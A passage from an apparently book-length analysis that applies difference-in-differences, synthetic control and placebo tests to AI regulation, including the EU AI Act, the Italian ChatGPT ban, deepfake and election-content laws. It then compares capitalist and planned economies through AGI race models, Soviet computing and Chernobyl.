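The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so 2018–20 is the period before and 2021–23 the period after. The estimated effect is (2.22 − 2.13) − (3.55 − 3.21) = 0.09 − 0.34 = −0.25 percentage points. Taken at face value, this means Europe would have spent another 0.25% of its GDP on R&D without the proposal.

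That reading assumes that without the proposal, R&D would have grown by the same amount in both places, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this for 2021–23, because nobody can observe what R&D would have been without the proposal, but the earlier columns give a hint. The gap widened by 0.28 points between 2015–17 and 2018–20, before the proposal, and then by slightly less. The −0.25 is probably the continuation of an old trend, and Tomić and Dragičević also find no acceleration when the EU adopted new rules.

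Even if the earlier trends had been parallel, something else could have happened at the same time as the law. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the last period, and the boom that followed favoured the country that already had most of the leading companies.

A sudden and short-lived rule makes this problem smaller. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and Italians lost access for four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. They estimate that losing ChatGPT cut the Italians' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Investors seem to have noticed too. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarises research by Jeremy Bertomeu and others, who found that Italian firms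 with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied the ban and found no significant overall effect on programmers' output. They compared the four days before it with the four days after, whereas Bonabi and colleagues used four months of data. The longer window is probably better because programming projects take weeks, but it also leaves more time for unrelated events in Italy to affect the result. Studying many programmers doesn't solve this problem, because only one country had the ban. Some Italians could also have reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which would make the ban look less harmful than a complete loss of access. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and think it made little difference.

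The Italian studies measure what happens when people can't use an AI product for a month. They are weak evidence about the effects of a permanent law on how companies develop AI, because companies had no time to move, redesign their products or hire lawyers.

### Synthetic control and Proposition 99

When no single place has followed the same trend as the affected one, researchers can try to construct a comparison from several places. In 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a packet and paid for a large anti-smoking campaign. Smoking was already falling across the country, so a drop in California after 1988 would prove little about the measure's effect. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller therefore estimated how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without it.

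The average of other states was a poor guide, as annual sales in packets per person show.

| Year | California | Synthetic California | Average of 38 other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |

Californians bought about 6 packets fewer than the average for the 38 states in 1975 and 24 fewer in 1988. Because this gap widened before the measure passed, difference-in-differences with these states would have violated the assumption of parallel trends.

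The synthetic California in the middle column is a weighted average of other states. Abadie and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They chose a donor pool of states that could contribute to the average. They left out four states that had started similar programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia, which left 38.
2. They listed things that predict smoking, such as cigarette prices, the share of young people and past cigarette sales.
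3. They had a computer find the weights that made the average most like California on this list before 1989.
4. They kept those weights fixed and followed the average until 2000.

In symbols, California is place 1 and the donors are places 2 to J + 1. X₁ is the list of California's characteristics before the measure, X₀ holds the same characteristics for every donor, and W is the set of weights. The computer chooses W to minimise

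√[(X₁ − X₀W)′ V (X₁ − X₀W)]

where V sets how much each characteristic counts. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1. The estimated effect in year *t* is then

effect = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

or California's actual sales minus the weighted average of the donors' sales.

In an invented example, sales before a law are 90 in the affected state and 120 and 80 in two donor states. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 reproduce the 90, since 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 80 = 90. After the law, sales in the donor states fall to 100 and 60, so sales in the synthetic state are 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70. If actual sales are 50, the estimated effect is 50 − 70 = −20. A before-and-after comparison would give −40, because it would wrongly include the drop of 20 that would have happened without the law.

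Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received positive weights in the synthetic California. By 2000, annual sales in the real California were about 26 packets per person lower than in the synthetic one.

The close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because past sales in those three years were among the characteristics the computer matched. Podestà and Madia note that the two lines nearly coincide from 1970 to 1988, which is stronger evidence. A weighted average could match California for two or three years by luck, but it is much less likely to match it for nineteen unless it responds to the same influences.

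The rule against negative weights keeps the researcher from inventing a comparison far outside anything observed, because a weighted average can never be higher than its highest donor or lower than its lowest. If the affected place is more extreme than all the donors, the match will be visibly bad, and Abadie and colleagues recommend not using the method. Researchers can also settle the weights before they look at what happened after the law, which makes it harder to pick the comparison that gives the answer they want.

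### The placebo test

The 26 packets could still be an accident, since any two lines will drift apart eventually. The placebo test shows how often that happens without a law. The researcher pretends that Utah passed Proposition 99, builds a synthetic Utah from the other donors, and measures the gap after 1988. After doing the same for every donor, the researcher ranks the real effect among the false ones. If *r* of the *N* places, counting the affected one, have an effect at least as extreme as the real one, then

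p = r/N

This p-value is the chance that the affected place would rank at least this high if the law had no effect and every place were equally likely to get each rank. With California and 38 donor states, the lowest possible value is 1/39, or about 0.026. Abadie and colleagues found that California's effect was unusually large by this standard.

If a place's synthetic version matched it badly before the law, the gap between them will often be large afterwards for that reason alone. Researchers therefore often rank places by how much the gap grew, dividing the average squared gap after the law by the average squared gap before it.

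### A synthetic EU

Tomić and Dragičević applied this method to the AI Act. Their outcome was the share of core AI technologies, such as neural networks and machine learning, in applications to the European Patent Office. They had 11 possible donors, and the best match was:

synthetic EU = 0.50 × United States + 0.22 × United Kingdom + 0.19 × South Korea + 0.10 × Switzerland

(The weights add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) After the Commission proposed the Act, the EU's share was 3.8 percentage points *higher* than the synthetic EU's. In the placebo test the EU ranked 7th of 12, so p = 7/12 = 0.583, which means that a country picked at random from the twelve would be about as likely as not to show a result like this.

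The test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so its failure to find an effect is little evidence that there was none. With 12 places, the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. The result would have missed the threshold even if AI patenting in the EU had collapsed and nowhere else had changed. A study needs at least 20 places to reach 0.05, and more data on the same 12 would not help.

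The synthetic EU may also match the real one too loosely before the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević give its typical error as 0.050 and call this a good fit. For the Green Deal, the EU's package of climate policies, they give a typical error of 0.122 and a later gap of 12.4 points, which they explain as a difference that existed all along. That suggests the errors are fractions, so 0.122 means 12.2 points. If so, the synthetic EU typically missed the real one by 5 points before the AI Act, more than the 3.8 points it missed by afterwards.

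Timing is a bigger problem. The data contain only one later year, 2021. The Commission didn't publish its proposal until late April, so almost four months of the "after" period came before it, and many of the inventions in applications filed after the proposal must have already been well under way. The EU didn't adopt the law until 2024, so the 3.8 points can't measure the effect of compliance with the AI Act or its enforcement.

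An effect could also have begun before April 2021, because the Commission had published an AI strategy in 2018 and a white paper in 2020. Tomić and Dragičević found that the number of AI patents tracked the growing number of such documents much more closely than it tracked the proposal. They interpret this as companies responding to the EU's commitment to AI. But officials may equally have written more about AI as it became more important, which would produce the same pattern without any effect on companies.

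The EU accompanied the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips and about €15.3 billion of research funding for digital technology and industry. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate the effects of regulation and spending but couldn't, because the correlation between the two was above 0.95. They therefore treat their result as the effect of regulation and spending combined. If the Act reduced patenting and the spending raised it by slightly more, the combination would look beneficial even though Busch's complaint about the Act was correct.

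The result of their simpler comparison depends on which countries the EU is compared with. Between 2016–20 and 2021, core AI patents grew by 97.9% in the EU and 78.6% in the United States, which they describe as the EU outperforming its rival. But growth in the rest of the world was 102.3%, slightly higher than in the EU.

The patent data make it hard to believe the extreme claim that the mere prospect of the AI Act stopped Europeans from inventing things. Any claim about the direction of its effect on patents is still at most "possible" on the scale of strength set out earlier.

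### Other outcomes, other verdicts

Researchers in Milan reached a much less favourable conclusion by counting new companies. Using difference-in-differences on more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023, they found that the EU produced significantly fewer after April 2021 than expected from the American trend. The result held up in several checks, including one that accounted for the GDPR, the EU's 2018 data protection law.

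This comparison has more later years than the patent study, but 2022 and 2023 were unusual. If ChatGPT led American investors to fund a wave of start-ups and European investors were slower to follow, the EU would have fallen behind the American trend with or without the AI Act. The number of start-ups in Europe could also have risen during a relative decline, as long as the number in America rose faster.

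*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, looks at share prices instead. It is an event study, which checks whether shares rose or fell unusually when some news came out. When the Commission proposed the Act, companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI earned higher returns than others. The paper's explanation is that experience with European regulators became more valuable. The effect was stronger for companies working on the kinds of AI that the Act treats as high-risk.

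Share prices respond within days, so ChatGPT can't have distorted this result. But the result compares companies with one another, so investors may still have thought that the Act would hurt every AI company, and the experienced ones least.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examines six years of data on approvals of AI medical devices, patents on them and venture capital for their makers. It finds no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act was announced, although one source showed a difference between EU and non-EU averages. Europe already had strict rules for medical devices, so one more law may have mattered less there than in lightly regulated industries.

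| Study | What it measures | Compared with | Result after the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomić and Dragičević | Core AI share of patents | Weighted average of four countries | 3.8 points higher, well within chance |
| The Milan study | New AI start-ups | United States | Significantly fewer |
| *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* | Share prices | Other companies | Higher for companies established in the EU and hiring for AI |
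| Graham and Nur Akcan | AI medical devices | Earlier years | No sustained significant change |

All four results could be correct, even though they look contradictory. Suppose that complying with the Act costs every company about the same amount. Large companies can afford it and keep filing patents, but some people who would have founded start-ups decide not to. Established companies then become more valuable because they have fewer new rivals. One politician could truthfully say that the Act discouraged entrepreneurs, and another that it didn't reduce patenting.

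The table doesn't establish this story. The four results would look much the same if the Act had done nothing, American start-ups had boomed for other reasons, and investors had been mistaken about the value of experience in Europe. None of the studies measures how capable Europe's best AI models are, which is what many people mean when they say that Europe is falling behind. All four date the change from the 2021 proposal, so they can't show what the Act has done since companies had to obey it.

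### Laws meant to reduce harm

All of this concerns innovation. Researchers can use the same methods to test whether a law made people safer, and they have tried to do so in two studies of American laws.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, when it was already clear that the president would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, lost a service provider and closed.

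Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined 4chan and two unnamed sites, all of which stayed open. On each site, they used other adult-content sections to build synthetic versions of the sections where people post or request deepfake pornography. They compared weekly posts in the real and synthetic sections until the end of September 2025.

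| Section | Weekly posts compared with synthetic version | Rank | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Nothing here looks like a general decline. The 4chan result has the same limit as the synthetic EU. The section ranked first, but with only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible value was 0.100.

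Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Displacement probably explains some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because MrDeepfakes was too small. Its users made 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of about 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, most of the new posts must have had another source.

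Better AI is one likely source of the increase. Convincing fake images became easier to make during 2025, which would have raised posting in the deepfake sections but had little effect on the donor sections, and a synthetic control can only remove influences that the donors share. The timing also raises doubts, because activity on Website A began to rise above its synthetic control in March, around the deadline for a British online safety law, and 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date back to the British deadline and still found an increase on Website A, but as they acknowledge, this can't show which law, if either, was responsible.

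The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the bill's passage quickly reduced this abuse on the three sites, and little reason to think that it made the abuse worse. The study doesn't cover the removal of images, since platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for it.

The second study concerns elections. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six American states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated content in campaigns or require campaigns to label it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, emails and posts on X from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates. They ran text and images through AI detectors and scored each campaign from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content).

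The study used two-way fixed effects, which extends difference-in-differences to many places that pass laws at different times. The method removes constant differences between states and changes shared by all states in a given year, then estimates whether candidates used less AI once their own state's law was in force. The estimates are on a transformed version of the score.

| Candidates | Estimated difference under a law | 95% interval |
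|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the federal interval excludes zero, but the federal and state estimates are close together and their intervals overlap almost completely. The results therefore don't show that the laws worked on candidates for Congress and failed on the rest. If the laws did nothing and the three groups were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one would cross the 5% threshold. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that the differences are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

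A separate regression in the study, which does less to remove fixed differences between states, shows why the before-and-after comparison matters. In that regression, candidates under a ban used about 15% more AI content than candidates without a law. Perhaps states were more likely to pass bans where campaigns were already using a lot of AI, but someone who relied on this figure could conclude that bans encourage AI use.

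The outcome is also a poor match for the laws, most of which cover only deceptive content. A candidate can raise the score without breaking any rule by having a chatbot draft an honest policy page, and would hardly lower it by giving up one damaging deepfake. The study might therefore have found almost no effect even if every law had worked perfectly. Testing whether the laws protected voters would require counting the deceptive items, and preferably the people they deceived.

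### Spillover

Every method in this section assumes that a law in one place does not affect the comparison places. Abadie and colleagues state this assumption, and it can fail even in their clean example. If some Californians avoided the new tax by buying cigarettes in Nevada, recorded sales would fall in California and rise in Nevada. Nevada is one of the five states in the synthetic California, so both changes would exaggerate the tax's estimated effect.

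AI companies can move more easily than smokers, and their products cross borders at no cost. Suppose the EU and the United States would each produce 1,000 AI start-ups a year without the AI Act. These invented figures show what difference-in-differences would estimate in two cases.

| | Change in EU | Change in US | Estimated effect on EU | Worldwide change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 founders move to the United States | −50 | +50 | −100 | 0 |
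| American companies follow EU rules at home | −50 | −30 | −20 | −80 |

The estimate is smaller for the more harmful law. In the first case it is twice the true loss to Europe, and the world as a whole has lost nothing. In the second case it is less than half the true loss, and the damage is worldwide.

*AI regulation* presents a theoretical model in which companies can adapt their products to a new rule or try to escape it by operating elsewhere. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would mostly adapt, staying in the European market and generally complying with the Act even in their American operations. If so, the United States has partly received the treatment too, which contaminates the comparison. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts this expectation with another, in which the EU's law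 is one approach among several and governments adjust to one another's rules. That would also contaminate the comparison, but less predictably.

British companies are at least as exposed, because many of them sell to the EU. The FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* cites a survey in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported delayed launches. An opinion piece quoting a survey is weak evidence, and the figure doesn't separate the two groups, but it is a reason for caution about a synthetic EU that is 22% British. If the proposal had lowered Britain's share of AI patents by 5 points, the synthetic EU's share would have fallen by 0.22 × 5 = 1.1 points, and the EU would have looked 1.1 points better than it should have.

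A researcher can drop contaminated donors, as Abadie and colleagues did with states that copied California. Doing so for the AI Act would worsen the match, because the United States and Britain make up 72% of the synthetic EU, and they are weighted that heavily because their AI industries resemble Europe's. The countries most like the EU are also likely to be the ones that trade with it most, so removing contaminated donors will usually have this effect.

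A study of 2021 has clean donors but almost no treatment to measure. Several more years of data would show what happens once regulators enforce the Act, but hardly any donors will still be clean by 2026. Those years include American limits on chip exports to China, one of the 11 donors, and California's SB 53, which applies to many of the companies that make the United States a useful comparison.

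Adding up the outcome across all the places involved would help, since a worldwide total doesn't change when a company moves. A researcher could also compare companies that earn most of their revenue in the EU with companies that earn little there. If the Act matters, it should affect the first group more, wherever those companies have their headquarters.

### Thatcher and British pensions

When the numbers are this uncertain, evidence from inside the case can support them. Podestà and Madia tried combining both kinds of evidence to assess whether Britain would have cut its state pensions if Margaret Thatcher had not come to power.

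The statistical half used an index of how generous each country's pensions were. Britain's score fell from 11.1 in 1979, when Thatcher first won, to 10.2 in 1989. Podestà built a synthetic Britain from other wealthy countries, matching it on characteristics such as unemployment, GDP per person and the share of people over 65. He left out the United States because Ronald Reagan was pursuing similar policies there. The real and synthetic scores were nearly the same before 1979. Afterwards, synthetic Britain's pensions became considerably more generous, while the real ones became less generous.

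The historical half covered how the government came to pass its most important pension reform, a 1986 law that let people leave the state's earnings-related scheme, or their employer's, and put the money in a personal pension. The Conservative manifesto of 1983 had been cautious about pensions. The radical ideas came from the Policy Unit in Thatcher's own office. A Labour prime minister is unlikely to have staffed that unit with free-market reformers, and Labour's leader, Neil Kinnock, had announced that his party would reverse any major change to the state scheme. Podestà and Madia conclude that a Thatcher government was necessary for the 1986 reform, though not sufficient.

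Only the statistical comparison could estimate the size of the effect and show how well the comparison matched. But it could not separate the effect of Thatcher's 1979 victory from that of her 1983 victory, because Britain had already had four years of her government by 1983, which left no unaffected period to match. The historical account could examine the 1983 election separately. It could also identify the people and decisions through which the election mattered, which the statistical comparison could not.

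Their agreement makes the conclusion more credible, but neither half can rule out that a Labour government would also have cut pensions. Kinnock was speaking in opposition, and the costs of an ageing population might have led Labour to trim pensions later. The synthetic Britain provides some evidence against this, since comparable countries were not cutting at the time, but Britain's finances might still have forced cuts.

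Podestà and Madia think that the combination works only under two conditions. First, the change must respect the minimal-rewrite rule, at least in its looser form, and affect one case while leaving many others unaffected. Second, the outcome must make sense both as a number and as an event, as pension reform does when it is studied through a pension index and a pension law. The Iraq War fails the second condition. One could count American troops in Iraq, but the other wealthy countries in the donor pool would supply only zeros, so the synthetic America would also be zero. The result would be that there would have been no invasion without George W. Bush, whether or not that is true. The yearly data needed to study 1914 don't exist.

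They think the most promising questions are about what an election did to one area of domestic policy and about the unintended effects of a policy. The main complaint about the AI Act, that it drives AI companies away, is of the second kind, since nobody passed the Act for that purpose. The outcome can be studied as a number, such as the number of start-ups, or as an event. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. A historian could ask whether Meta would have made the same decision with the GDPR in force but no AI Act, while a statistician could compare the supply of AI products in Europe with a synthetic alternative.

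The AI Act fits the first condition less well, because the same few companies sell in Europe and in almost every country that could serve as a donor. Podestà and Madia also allow a looser arrangement, in which researchers use each method for a different link in the causal chain. Historical evidence could establish which products companies withheld because of the Act, and a statistical comparison could then estimate what Europeans lost by not having them, much as Bonabi and colleagues did for Italian programmers without ChatGPT.

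## Comparing economic systems

Economic systems are harder to compare than AI laws because almost every fully planned economy had collapsed or turned to markets by the early 1990s, decades before anyone built a large language model. People who link capitalism or planning to AI risk therefore usually begin with theories about what companies and officials want.

### Competition and the neglect of safety

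One theory is that companies competing for profit neglect safety because whoever slows down loses. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. More speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while more safety lowers the risk of "doom" but takes longer. If more companies split the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

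Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 150, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. Winning is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if nine others are racing anyway, a company that stays out still expects to lose 75. Joining gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning and reduces its expected loss to 70, provided that one more competitor doesn't change the risk. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as saying that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

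The model assumes an enormous prize for being first, a real possibility of catastrophe, and a trade-off in which money spent on safety doesn't also speed up development. The trade-off is the most debatable assumption, because some safety work also improves the product. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. The model therefore doesn't imply that governments should always restrict resources.

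*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race, over the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%.

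These figures can't confirm that competition makes real labs hurry, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and then set the strength of competition so that the model's labs would race that fast. The model is more useful for comparing two causes of the labs' haste, competition and the fact that each lab bears only a fraction of the risk it creates. Removing competition first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65% of the gap, but only 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

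Competition can also delay AI releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release a system too early in order to be first, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

The mathematics of an AI race doesn't depend on the rivals having shareholders. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two rivals whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a predictable point, but if they find out slowly, they may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests the same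 about its own model, in which evenly matched rivals may pause near a safety threshold but race once they are well beyond it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that countries may sacrifice safety measures for speed if they think others aren't taking similar ones.

The models therefore support the claim that rivalry, rather than capitalism itself, drives races. Two planned economies that feared each other could race as hard as two companies, while a worldwide capitalist monopoly would have nobody to race. Anyone who blames capitalism must also argue that a planned world would have fewer rivals, or rivals who could more easily check whether the others had stopped. Given how much the Soviet Union hid from its own citizens, it is hard to believe that planners would have been easier to monitor.

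### Would planners want AI as much?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that capitalism speeds up AI progress, which he mostly counts in capitalism's favour. AI progress depends largely on accumulating computers, and under capitalism the people who buy the computers keep the income from them. A planned economy could in theory spend 20% of its GDP on computing, but the officials who decided this might gain little more from it than anyone else, so they would have only a weak incentive to push for it.

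The philosopher David Chalmers told Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wrote a long article on AI risk for *Jacobin*, that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely still thinks companies have more reason to pursue it than governments do. A company can greatly raise its profits by replacing its workers with AI, whereas a government must weigh growth and military power against unrest and lost support. He also expects governments to pay more of the cost of preventing a catastrophe, because companies can leave that cost to the rest of society.

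Barnett and Chalmers may both be right, but about different kinds of technology. Officials who gain little from better consumer goods can have very strong reasons to want better weapons. So how hard a planned economy would have pursued AI may depend on whether its leaders saw AI as a consumer good or a weapon.

### Kornai's list of innovations

The best-known evidence on speed comes from János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who spent much of his career under central planning. His *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010) lists 87 revolutionary civilian innovations since 1917, the year of the Russian Revolution. None came first from a socialist country. Kornai attributes this to capitalism's strong incentives for enterprise and innovation, and thinks the socialist system could develop, at most, new military products.

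In 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States did, so low spending doesn't explain the result. Chance could explain it, depending on how many innovations one would have expected from socialist countries. If each innovation independently had a probability *s* of coming from a socialist country, the chance of finding none in 87 would be (1 − *s*)⁸⁷.

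| Expected socialist share | Chance of none in 87 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 42% |
| 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

The Soviet Union alone produced nearly a tenth of the world's output in the middle of the century, but five per cent is a less modest expectation than that share suggests. Russia was poor when the communists took power, and poor countries pioneer few products under any system. The Soviet Union and Mongolia were also the only lasting socialist states before the 1940s.

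The innovations are also not independent, because a company that succeeds with one computer product is well placed to launch the next. If the 87 innovations amounted to only 30 independent chances, a system with an expected share of 5% would produce none of them about 21% of the time.

The result also depends on Kornai's choices. He credits the company that first brought a product to market, which favours economies where many companies are trying to sell products. He also concedes that his selection is arbitrary. Another author could have included the nuclear power station that Soviet engineers connected to a public electricity grid in 1954, the first in the world, or Rubik's Cube, which was on sale in Budapest toy shops by the end of 1977, some three years before an American company made it a worldwide craze. A few such entries would weaken the statistical evidence considerably. If the expected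 socialist share is 5%, the chance of one or none in 87 is about 6%, and the chance of two or fewer is about 18%.

The exclusion of military innovations from Kornai's list matters most for AI. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 on a rocket that its engineers had designed to carry nuclear warheads, so a planned economy could lead in a technology when its rulers cared enough about it. The list is good evidence about household appliances and office equipment, but weaker evidence about a technology that governments treat as strategically important.

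His tables of Soviet lags are harder to dismiss, because they measure how long planned economies took to adopt products that already existed, often many years. Soviet engineers, for example, were among the pioneers of continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, but by 1987 the Soviet Union made only about a sixth of its steel this way, while Japan made more than nine-tenths. Soviet managers had output targets to meet and no competitor to fear, so they had little reason to shut down a working plant and install a better one.

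### Soviet computing and AI

Computers were useful for both weapons and offices, which makes them a better guide to AI than rockets or toasters. In the early 1950s the Soviet press denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. But *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) points out that the campaign did not hold back early computers, which the state and the military treated as a high priority. A Soviet computer was running in Kiev by 1951, about three years after the first British machine that stored its own program.

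The Soviet Union later fell behind in computing, and in the late 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov, the main organiser of Soviet AI research, told the Academy of Sciences that the lag in computers and software was still growing. He estimated that 250 people worked on AI in the Soviet Union, compared with probably several thousand in the United States. Pospelov was asking for a new council on AI, so he had a reason to overstate the gap. Still, Soviet specialists who met their American colleagues in the 1970s had already concluded that Soviet theory was comparable but that funding, training and equipment were worse.

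Barnett's argument fits this record only partly. Soviet planners had their own reason to want computers, which was to run the plan. From the 1960s the Ukrainian computer scientist Viktor Glushkov promoted OGAS, a nationwide network for managing the economy, and in the 1980s Pospelov piloted a system called Granite to connect the separate management computers in Soviet industry. The historian Benjamin Peters blames infighting among ministries and other institutions for the failure to build OGAS as Glushkov had envisioned it. If he is right, the planned economy suffered from too much internal rivalry, the fault critics usually find in capitalism.

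Soviet AI also had different aims. Its leaders wanted tools to help people manage complicated systems such as oil fields, and most of them rejected the idea that a machine could think. "Artificial intelligence in the literal sense of the word does not exist", Pospelov told the Academy in the same year that he asked it to support the field. A country with this attitude might never have tried to build AGI, which would have made its AI development slower and safer. But the attitude could easily have changed after a foreign success, since Soviet leaders had often copied Western technology.

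Some of the most promising Soviet work took place outside the official AI programme. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, developed a theory of how machines can learn from examples, and they belonged to neither of the Academy's AI bodies. Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in the United States around 1990 and helped to develop one of the most widely used learning methods of the following decade. American AI researchers had also neglected machine learning, spending much of the 1970s and 1980s on hand-written rules, so Vapnik's later success is weak evidence that planning held back a good idea and capitalism allowed it to develop.

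The lag in hardware may also be partly due to export controls. From around 1950 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology, including computers, to the communist countries, though it is unclear how much of the lag this caused. Export controls can't explain why the Soviet Union was so slow to use its own method of casting steel, and the similar pattern in many industries suggests that planning itself slowed the spread of civilian technology. That conclusion deserves "direction known" on the scale of strength set out earlier, but a conclusion about military computing deserves no more than "more likely than not".

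### Chernobyl and the question of safety

Developing a technology slowly can still be dangerous. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, shows that central planning doesn't guarantee safety, but capitalist countries have had serious reactor accidents too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents* compares Chernobyl with the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States and Fukushima in Japan.

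| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Market | Planned | Market |
| Operator | Private company | State | Private company |
| Containment | Yes | No | Yes, but radiation escaped |
| Damage | About a third of one core melted | Explosion destroyed the reactor | Three cores melted |
| Radiation released | Small | Very large | Large |

The table lists one very bad accident under planning, and one very bad and one less serious accident under markets, which is far too little data to compare accident rates. We can learn more from the causes. Chernobyl's operators were testing whether the spinning turbines could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The region needed electricity that afternoon, so they postponed the test until after midnight and left it to an unprepared crew. The crew then let the power fall to a level at which this type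 of reactor became unstable. When an operator pressed the emergency button, graphite tips on the control rods increased the reaction instead of stopping it.

Reactor design is therefore one alternative to the economic system as an explanation. *A Perspective on Chernobyl* (Levenson, 1986) lists many differences between Chernobyl and American reactors, from the lack of containment to the role of safety reviews, and says that no single one accounts for the difference in safety. Levenson worked for Bechtel, an American engineering company that built nuclear plants. His conclusion that the accident posed no challenge to American safety decisions suited his employer, but nobody seriously disputes the reactor's design faults.

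The reactor's design and the economic system are not entirely separate causes, however. Soviet planners chose the design used at Chernobyl partly because existing factories could make its components, and they accepted the lack of full containment partly because the reactor was so large. If planning led to the design, holding the design constant would hide part of planning's effect.

Finland's experience helps separate them. In the 1970s the country bought two Soviet reactors of a different type for its plant at Loviisa and had them built with Western-style containment and instruments. Soviet industry could evidently supply equipment for a safer plant when a customer insisted. This suggests that the problem was a lack of demanding customers and regulators in the Soviet Union, though none of the three countries in the table had an independent regulator when it licensed the reactors.

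Secrecy is another possible cause. Three years before the Chernobyl explosion, designers warned the plant's management about the control rods, and nobody acted. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators alone, and Soviet experts didn't fully set out the design faults until a 1992 report. But ignoring warnings isn't distinctively socialist. The company that ran Fukushima repeatedly dismissed estimates, including some from its own experts, that its seawall was too low. The two countries differed more clearly in their response afterwards, as a commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the government, the regulators and the company within about sixteen months of the accident.

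Secrecy depends on a country's politics at least as much as on its economic system. Britain had a market economy, yet after a fire at the state-run Windscale reactor in 1957, its government withheld the full report for thirty years. Windscale made plutonium for bombs, so military secrecy may explain both cases better than economic planning does. But every long-lived planned economy was also a dictatorship, so there is no lasting example of central planning with a free press.

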